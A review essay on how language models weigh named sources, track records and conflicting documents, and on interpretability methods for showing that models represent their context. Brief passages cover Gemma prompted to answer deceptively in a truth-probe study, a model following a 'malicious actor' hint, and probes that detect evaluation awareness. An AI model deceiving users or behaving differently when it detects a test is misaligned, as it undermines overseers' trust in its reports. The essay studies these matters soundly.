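A model that trusts an unreliable website may have misjudged the site's reliability, or it may have judged it correctly but failed to use that judgment. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these failures apart with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what share of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, they told the model that a real news site gave a particular figure and asked it to answer again. The figure was either the true value or a third, half, double or triple of it.

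The 132 news sites varied in popularity and reliability, as measured by a score that combines several sets of ratings. The size of the models' revisions had a correlation of only 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relation. When two sites of different reliability made the same claim, the models revised their answer more for the more reliable site in 51–52% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

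In another condition, the researchers asked the models to rate each site before revising. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so they were partly accurate but wrong for many sites. The size of the revisions correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings but at only 0.09 with the published scores. This last correlation was low both because the ratings were inaccurate and because the models applied them only partly.

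The 0.46 may overstate how much the models used their ratings. The prompt that asked for a rating also contained the claim, so a model could have given a site a low rating because its figure looked absurd. The rating and the revision would then agree even if the site's name had no effect.

Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures but not at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, kept a correct answer 92% of the time when a site contradicted it, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its correlation with source reliability was still 0.03. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice an implausible number, while judging a news site requires specific knowledge that training may not supply.

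### Preferences among named sources

In other experiments, source names strongly affected models' judgments. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) showed 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but different source names, and asked which was better. Larger models in particular had strong preferences, and models from different companies largely agreed.

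These preferences depended on the subject. The models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% when it was computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This pattern is consistent with models estimating how good a source is at a particular thing, and a single favourable association with each name could not produce it.

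Other results fit that account less well. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Some models favoured news sources with more followers, and others favoured those with fewer. Telling models to disregard the source mostly failed.

The difference from Learn2Discern probably comes from the task. When two items are equivalent, the model can choose only by name, so even a slight preference can decide nearly every case. In Learn2Discern, the model had its own estimate and a specific figure to compare it with, so a slight preference would be hard to see.

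A source's name can also sway a model's choice when one item is better than the other. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and papers that met a list of requirements. When an item that met one requirement fewer than its rival came from a preferred source and the better item came from a disfavoured one, the models chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. When the sources were swapped, they almost never chose the worse item. Hiding the source weakened the preference, and so did filling in missing information about the items. Part of the preference therefore seems to come from models using a source's reputation to guess what the listing leaves out, which is reasonable.

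### When the documents disagree

A chatbot that searches the web often finds pages that contradict one another. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models conflicting documents from invented sources. The models favored claims from institutions over those from individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

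Whether that is a mistake depends on where the repetitions come from. Suppose a 95% source supports option A and several 60% sources support option B. The 95% source multiplies the odds of A against B by 57. Each independent 60% source multiplies the odds of B against A by 4.5, so two give a factor of 20, and three give 91, which is enough to outweigh the source for A. If the second and third sources copied the first, the factor for B stays at 4.5 and A should remain much more likely. In the experiment, repetition alone was enough, so the models seem to have counted copies as independent evidence. A method that Schuster and colleagues developed reduced this effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

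Some systems deliberately use agreement between documents. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each document by its similarity to the other search results and gives the scores to the model. On one set of questions, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 43% to 50%. The researchers note that the method can give unreliable documents high scores when they make up more than half of the results.

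A model can also report a disputed claim as if it were settled. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting web pages on 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They split each answer into claims and compared each claim with every page. A claim that acknowledged both sides counted as supported by both. Even so, 50–56% of the claims were supported by at least one page and contradicted by another. Prompting for balance changed this share by less than two percentage points, and the strongest prompt made Qwen3-32B slightly worse.

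Noticing the conflict is unlikely to be the main difficulty. In a separate test, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 93% accurate at telling whether a set of documents disagreed about a claim. But the measure of whether answers ignore conflicts checks only whether they mention disagreement, not how well they weigh it. It treats all pages alike, so an answer that rightly sided with nine good pages against one bad one, without mentioning the bad one, would also count as ignoring a conflict.

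### Scientists and spiritual leaders

A source's reliability depends on the subject, and models can distinguish between subjects more sharply than people do. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested six models on deliberately empty New Age statements, such as "It is in refining that we are guided", attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study rated the scientist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve comparisons and about the same in the other two.

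Guan then rewrote the statements with the vocabulary of physics but kept them meaningless, so neither speaker was more likely to be right. Ten of the twelve comparisons now favoured the scientist, mainly because the spiritual leader lost credibility. The models seem to have responded to whether the words suited the speaker, which a model could learn from how often scientists and spiritual leaders use such words in its training text. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so it is unclear how far this extends.

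In a second study, people became less confident in both religious and scientific beliefs after hearing that experts shared these beliefs but called their mechanisms "a mystery". Models answering as those same people became less confident in the scientific beliefs, by 1.0 to 1.6 points out of 7, but their confidence in the religious ones barely changed.

### Learning a source's record from the prompt

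A prompt can include a source's track record, so that the model doesn't have to rely on reputation. Guan's third study did this with two invented villagers, Oren and Teo, who forecast each week whether the river would be high or low. The prompt listed their forecasts and the outcomes for twenty weeks. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10 times, and the names were swapped in half of the prompts. The models then rated how likely a new forecast from each villager was to be true.

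A reasoner with no other information would expect the better forecaster to be right about 86% of the time (19/22, by the usual rule of adding one success and one failure) and the other to be right 50% of the time. For a forecast that started at even odds, the gap between the two should therefore be about 36 points.

| Model | Extra credence for the better forecaster |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41 points |
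| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16 |

All six models used the record, and several gave it close to the right weight. GPT-5's smaller gap may be partly due to miscounting. It gave an average answer of 14.25 when asked how many forecasts the better villager had got right, and the correct gap for that count is about 19 points.

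A forecaster's record also affected the models' credence in that forecaster's claims on some other subjects. Villagers explained events such as a recurring fever by either a natural cause (conditions in the goat pens) or a spiritual one (spirits of the burial ground). Five models' credence in natural explanations was 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed them, while their credence in spiritual explanations was at most 6 points higher. For Llama, the record affected almost nothing beyond new forecasts, not even other facts about the river.

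The effect on claims about spirits may have been small only because the models rated these claims near zero whoever made them. Guan tested this by having the models answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist. In that role, the models rated the spiritual claims between 26% and 63% before anyone endorsed them. In Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the better forecaster still added only 5 to 9 points to spiritual claims, compared with 25 or 26 to natural ones. In Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of claim disappeared, so the low starting point was probably the whole explanation for that model.

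All six models gave the better forecaster less extra credence on natural causes when he said a river spirit supplied his forecasts than when he said he read a marked post in the water, even though his record was the same in both cases.

A source's track record can help a model answer questions as well as rate forecasts. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), Zhou, Song and colleagues had models read other AI agents' past answers and build a profile of each agent before answering. With this method and some reward training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model outperformed a 30-billion-parameter one that didn't see the past answers. Because the smaller model also had more information, the comparison doesn't show how much the method alone contributed.

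How a prompt presents a record may also affect how much weight models give it. Li and colleagues gave models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the same counts, and measured how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. Both should have been worth 64. Across nine models, the list was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the totals, both forms were worth 58 to 67. The study used coin tosses, but models could easily weigh a log of forecasts differently from the sentence "right 18 times out of 20".

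### Obedience or belief?

A model that picks the dog's answer may not be treating the dog as reliable. It may be giving the answer the user seems to want, or treating the hint as an instruction. In one case, Gemma wrote that it had to "adhere to the instruction" and select the malicious actor's letter, which supports the instruction reading. Other written reasoning suggests that the model did credit the source. SmolLM3-3B, the third model in the hint study, reasoned, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is."

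In one control experiment, Kawada and Kellis gave nine models the same wrong number, either as a statement by the user or as the output of a tool. All nine adopted the tool's number more often, which a tendency to please the user wouldn't explain. They also compared two statements by the same user, "I believe the answer is" and "my calculator showed". All nine models adopted the number more often in the calculator version, with a median difference of 18 percentage points. But developers train models to rely on tools, so these results could partly reflect deference to tools rather than to users.

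*BASIL* (2025) used a similar control and found that models do defer somewhat to the user. They moved further towards a belief when it was the user's than when it was a third party's.

Varying the source's stated accuracy is a stricter control because the user's apparent wishes stay the same. A model that only obeyed the user would shift equally at every accuracy, while one that believed the source would shift by a factor of 3r/(1−r), where r is the stated accuracy. That factor is 1 at 25%, which means no shift. But on a logarithmic scale, the shift at 25% was about two-thirds as large as the shift at 95% in Qwen and five-sixths as large in Gemma. By this test, most of the response in the two small models did not come from belief in the stated accuracy.

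The remainder could reflect a mistaken belief about the source rather than obedience. People rarely mention a predictor that is no better than chance, so a model might infer that this one is better than the prompt claims. The negated hint doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because a model that obeys the professor would also avoid the option the professor rejects.

Another control is to ask the model in a separate conversation whether the proposed answer is correct. Kawada and Kellis did this with logic puzzles and found that models adopted 93–100% of the invalid solutions they had rejected when asked to check them. Adopting an answer therefore doesn't show that the model would judge it correct, or that the model is being obedient, since it may not have checked the answer without being asked.

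A cleaner experiment would vary the user's opinion and the source's accuracy independently. The user could favour option A and quote a predictor that names B, with a stated accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%. A model that followed the user's opinion would keep answering A, while one that used the source's stated accuracy would change the odds of B by the corresponding Bayes factor. Asking the model how likely the predictor is to be right, rather than which option is correct, would remove some of the pressure to agree with the user.

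Guan's river forecasts already meet part of this standard. The user gave no opinion about the new forecast and asked for a probability, and the two villagers differed only in their forecasting records. Obedience to the user therefore can't explain why the same forecast received 16 to 41 points more credence when it came from one villager than when it came from the other.

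## What it takes to show that a model represents its context

The models in Guan's experiment may have used the better villager's record to estimate how reliable he was. Or they may have relied on a simpler pattern, that a long run of correct predictions in a text usually precedes another correct one. Both explanations differ from a pooled average, but only an estimate of his reliability would represent the source.

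### An argument with a missing premise

The case against pooled averaging is short:

1. If a model's answers were pooled averages, it would answer a given question in the same proportions in every context.
2. Models answer the same question differently in different contexts.
3. Therefore, models' answers are not pooled averages.

The first premise is true by definition. Plenty of evidence supports the second. For example, GPT-4o favours either GPT or Gemini depending on one line in its prompt. The conclusion follows, although it allows some pooling.

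A system's answers can vary with the context in this way without the system representing that context, so the variation alone doesn't show that language models *represent* theirs. For example, a program could use a table with one row for each document label, giving the goldfish myth a probability of 5% if a page is labelled "encyclopedia" and 70% if it is labelled "forum". Its answers would vary as the context-weighted mixture requires, but the program would only be matching a word. If an encyclopedia article were labelled "forum", the program would answer 70%, whatever the article said.

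A test for representation could require the right answers in contexts the system has never met. To pass, a lookup table keyed to whole passages would need a row for each passage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites an experiment in which Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, made legal moves 99.98% of the time even after its developers had removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data.

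Yetman argues that if a lookup table groups similar inputs and gives each group one answer, the groups are learned representations of features of the input. A defender of lookup tables could propose this looser kind to handle unfamiliar words. For example, it could translate "kitty" as *chaton* because "kitty" shares pairs of letters with "kitten". A similar reply applies to Chiang's comparison of language models to JPEGs, since compression is a way to form representations and a model that compresses can therefore still have them.

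Generalisation makes it implausible that a model is just a lookup table, but it doesn't show how the model works internally. Suppose two models give identical probabilities for every possible prompt. One estimates the kind of text and uses that estimate for every question. The other has a separate rule for each question, so its rules for questions about goldfish and bridges respond to Latin names independently. We can't tell the two apart by prompting them. Yetman makes the same point with a driver who has to collect her children from school on an unfamiliar route. Her arriving home with them doesn't show whether she used a map, tried every road or turned right at every corner.

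Editing the models' internals would tell them apart. Changing the one model's estimate would shift its answers to all the questions together, while changing the other's goldfish rule would shift only its answers about goldfish.

Some differences inside a model have no effect on its output. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) proves that one can rescale a layer's activations and build the reverse operation into the next layer without changing any output. If one layer multiplies a value by 1,000 and the next divides it by 1,000, the value dominates the activations but has no more influence than before. A feature's prominence in the activations is therefore poor evidence of how much the model relies on it.

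### Four standards

Evidence that a model represents its context can meet increasingly strong standards:

1. *Dependence*: the output varies with the context.
2. *Decodability*: a probe can read the context from the activations.
3. *Control*: changing that internal state changes the output as predicted.
4. *Reuse*: the same state serves new tasks, and it can be mistaken.

The program with the table of labels shows dependence without decodability. If the labels are missing, its internal state is the same for an encyclopedia page and a forum page, so a probe cannot distinguish them.

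*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* gives an example of a variable that can be decoded from a network but has little effect on its output. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences governed by two hidden variables, then trained them further on a task whose correct answers depended on only one. When this further training used example answers, a probe could still read the other variable's effect on the next token with 98% of its original score. But swapping in a history that differed only in that variable changed the network's choices just 15% as much as it had before the further training. Reward training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model earned the same reward, and the network still made full use of the variable. Post-training could likewise leave an assistant with information about its context that no longer affects its answers.

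Balcells and colleagues met the standard of control when they overwrote belief states in their work with strings of letters. Steering a model's prediction about a coin also meets it, but in two of the models described below, a few new tosses undo the change, so the model does not use the edited state in later reasoning as it would use a real belief.

The possibility of error separates tracking a source from tracking its style. A hoax written like an encyclopedia article should put a model into the same state as a genuine article, and its answers about the hoax should then go wrong together. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which a network gives the wrong answer because it represents two different inputs as the same. Yetman doesn't make error a requirement, partly because representations don't explain success or failure by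 themselves. For example, a driver can still cross Toronto using a map that gets only the highways right.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports a clear case of reuse. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on a puzzle in which each move changes a visible position and may flip a hidden bit, depending on the order of the moves. The model writes down the position and the bit after every move. They then flipped the model's internal representation of the bit without changing the written text. Under two versions of the rules, the model's next step followed from the edited bit in 80% and 91% of tests, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same complexity. When they changed the upcoming move, the result changed to match.

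The edit had therefore changed the value the model was computing from, rather than just forcing a particular answer. The internal bit could also be wrong, since the model continued from a value that contradicted the text it had written. However, the puzzle has only eight states, and the researchers had trained the model to write each of them out. No one has shown as clearly that a model represents the source of a web page.

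Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, looked for reuse in models without such training. They recorded the activations after a passage, then chose an instruction, such as comparing or combining facts from the passage. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, one compact code shared by all the instructions described the models' responses about as accurately as separate codes did, and more concisely. Blocking the pathways that matched the shared code removed 75% of the effect of an edit, while blocking comparable pathways removed 15%. However, the method wrongly reported a single shared code in one of 12 small networks built without one.

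### A newspaper's reputation inside a model

Most of the evidence on how models weigh named sources comes from their answers. In *Brand-as-Memory* (July 2026), Liao and Cao looked for a source's reputation inside vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They made screenshots of six articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a telescope, and added the names of eight news outlets. For each screenshot, they asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and measured the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

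With the articles unchanged, the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave the *New York Times* a score of +6.32 (a 99.8% probability of "Yes") and the *National Enquirer* −4.59 (1%). The reputable outlets always appeared in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid one, but without a masthead the two layouts' scores differed by only about 1 point. The scores correlated at 0.88 with ratings by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, although with eight outlets the plausible range runs from 0.26 to 1. The model differed most from those ratings on the *Daily Mail*, which the website rates low and the model scored at +1.48 (81%).

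Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article, both with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The table shows the average log-odds of "Yes" for the original question and for a question about whether the article cites specific sources.

| Outlet | Article | Credible source? | Cites specific sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
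| Reputable | Well sourced | +4.87 | +2.17 |
| Reputable | Poorly sourced | +1.58 | −7.27 |
| Less reputable | Well sourced | −1.00 | +2.40 |
| Less reputable | Poorly sourced | −4.21 | −6.99 |

The outlet's name affected the model's credibility judgments 1.79 times as much as the article's quality did. Liao and Cao call this an override of the evidence, since the model could clearly distinguish well-sourced articles from poorly sourced ones. But they asked the model whether the *source* was credible, and one poorly sourced article is a weak reason to stop trusting Reuters. When the model was told to judge only the evidence and ignore the outlet, the ratio fell to 0.05.

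A simple probe for this reputation separated the reputable outlets from the others perfectly at every layer, including the first. That wasn't enough to locate the reputation inside the model, because the probe could have memorised the eight names. Probes trained on arbitrary labels for the outlets also did fairly well. A stricter probe had to predict the score of an outlet left out of its training data. It worked best at layer 19 of 28, with an R² of 0.79.

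Liao and Cao then copied activations at the last position from a *Daily Mail* page into the same article under the *National Enquirer* name. Copying them at layer 17 or earlier closed almost none of the gap in credibility, but copying them closed 37% of it at layer 19 and 85% at layer 21. In a second model, InternVL3-8B, the effect appeared at about the same relative depth. They conclude that the model forms its judgment in these layers. However, they copied activations only at the last position, so the judgment could have formed in earlier layers at the masthead's positions and reached the last position at layer 19.

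Finally, they used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for low credibility and added it while the model read pages from reputable outlets. On poorly sourced articles, this reduced the gap between reputable and less reputable outlets by 41%, and the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to article quality. The feature also worked on outlets they hadn't used to find it, such as NPR, with 61% of the original strength.

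Liao and Cao call the steering selective because the scores of the less reputable outlets stayed the same, but they did not steer those pages. A feature that merely favoured the word "No" would also lower the score. They ruled out a bias towards "Yes" in the original scores by reversing the question, and repeating the steering with the reversed question would help check for a bias towards "No".

This study meets the standard of control and part of the standard of reuse. The state carries over to new outlets, and the *Daily Mail* score suggests that it can be wrong. But the steering experiments used only questions about credibility. A more informative test would steer the feature and then check whether the model revises a numerical estimate less when the outlet reports a different figure, as in the Learn2Discern tests.

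### How much evidence a belief rests on

An intervention can change a model's answer in the predicted direction without giving the model the belief that would normally produce that answer. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest that a coin is fair. If the next toss is heads, an observer who started with no expectations should raise the probability of heads to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026), Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's *content*, which is the current prediction, from its *weight*, which is the number of new observations it is worth.

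To measure weight, they gave models evidence with a proportion π of heads, added m new tosses with a proportion κ, and fitted the resulting prediction:

$$p = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here a is the remaining influence of the old evidence, S is the influence of the new tosses, and w is the weight. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the old evidence has four times as much influence as the new, so w is 16 × 4 = 64.

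The clearest test used the study's lists and summaries of 64 tosses, limited to cases where the model's estimates from the two differed by at most two percentage points. The same 16 tosses were then added to both. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved about equally far after both, but only when the question was about the next toss. Five of the six models therefore revised nearly equal estimates by different amounts after the same new evidence.

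Li and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by taking the average difference between each model's activations for coin-toss records with 75% and 25% heads and adding it once, near the end of a record. This shifted the prediction for the next toss as much as the real records did. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the shift remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% of the shift produced by real records. The steered shift persisted after a passage of the same length about a town library, so the new tosses had reduced it, rather than the extra text.

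Qwen3.8-27B kept 40% of the shift in one version of the test, compared with 29% for a real record. The edit may have lasted because most of the model's layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to all the earlier text. But the researchers edited activations in only one model of this design, so they couldn't tell whether the design or some other difference between the models was responsible.

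The researchers propose that models store an answer but not how much evidence supports it, and recover that amount each time by rereading the text. On this account, a steered belief is fragile because no text supports it. In one check, they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from all later positions in Llama-3.1-8B. The record kept only 34% of its influence on the prediction and 29% of its weight, even though the model had processed the visible tosses with the hidden ones in view. If this account is right, a model can track its context without storing a full summary of it, as long as the text remains available. The evidence is limited to coin tosses, and the researchers could judge the steering from the predictions of only three models.

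### Information that a model never uses

A probe may find information that the model ignores, so *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats probing as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where a model had answered wrongly, and the probe picked the right answer out of about 50 candidates 74% of the time.

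*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in Gemma-2-9B, instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. The researchers broke down a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to the probe but not especially to the model's output changed 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random features. Removing features that ranked high for both changed 13–27%. Some difference was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their effect on the output. The difference was smaller on held-out statements, at 12% against 8.5%.

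A probe can also detect something other than the property it was trained to detect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to tell test questions from ordinary requests. The probe labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in test format. Training on both kinds of prompt in both formats reduced this error to 7.2%. Even the retrained probe may have learned to recognise where the prompts came from, because the informal "tests" were opening lines from a single collection of dialogues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reduces this risk by using pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic.

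Better baselines answer part of the objection. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a floor, the score possible from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the score possible from the entire input:

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg applied this to a small transformer that combines the results of several studies and has to infer how much their true effects differ. A probe recovered 78% of the available information on familiar data and 82% on unfamiliar data. Its R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, mainly because the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims about what language models represent, including truth and the demographics of their users. Some held up, but the wording of the input largely explained the results behind others.

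No baseline can show that a model uses the information a probe recovers, so showing this takes interventions. Interventions can also reveal what probes miss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects and found that replacing some activations changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent something.

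### Edits that push a model too far

Steering with a large enough vector may produce the expected output by putting the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Shih and colleagues tested this with vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating from English to Spanish, when the examples in the prompt have been scrambled. The effective vectors were 77 times as large as the natural change in activations in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. At those sizes, they produced 54% of the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer in Qwen, and 82% in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, they produced less than 2% of that effect.

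Copying the correct activations into that layer alone also had almost no effect, so the successful steering had not recreated the state the model normally uses there. Steering with persona features raises the same doubt, unless researchers compare how far it moves those features with how much they vary naturally. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer in each model, and they chose both because steering worked well there.

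The objection is weaker against edits that use states the model has produced itself. Liao and Cao's copying experiment took its activations from a real page, and in the puzzle experiment, a hidden state copied from another run worked as well as the constructed edit. The size of an edit doesn't settle the question, because a small edit can still favour one word and a large one might change a genuine estimate. A better test is to give the model new input after the edit. If the model applies a new move to the edited state, or weighs new tosses against the edited belief as it would against a real one, the edit has done more than favour an answer.

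### What a model says about its context

A model's answers to questions about its context may not match its behavior. Liao and Cao also asked for credibility ratings from 1 to 7, but dropped them because they were uninformative. In the coin experiments, Li and colleagues measured a model's belief both by asking for an estimate and by having it predict the next toss in the sequence. When Llama-3.1-8B read a list of 64 tosses, its predictions largely followed the proportion of heads (a slope of 0.74, where 1 is perfect), but its estimates of the number of heads in the next 100 tosses barely did (0.02). When a source told it the probability of heads, its estimates followed the stated probability, but its predictions barely did (0.01).

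A model's answers can also understate what it has taken in. Qwen3.8-27B gave estimates that followed the list almost perfectly (0.97), but when asked to count the heads, it was right only 7% of the time.

A model's report about its context is still behaviour, and it is useful to the extent that it predicts other behaviour. In the larger models, estimates and predictions agreed more closely. This agreement does not establish self-knowledge, because a model could describe its context accurately by rereading the prompt, as any outside reader could. Li and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can predict how it will revise a belief better than an observer who sees only the same text, but they did not run that test.
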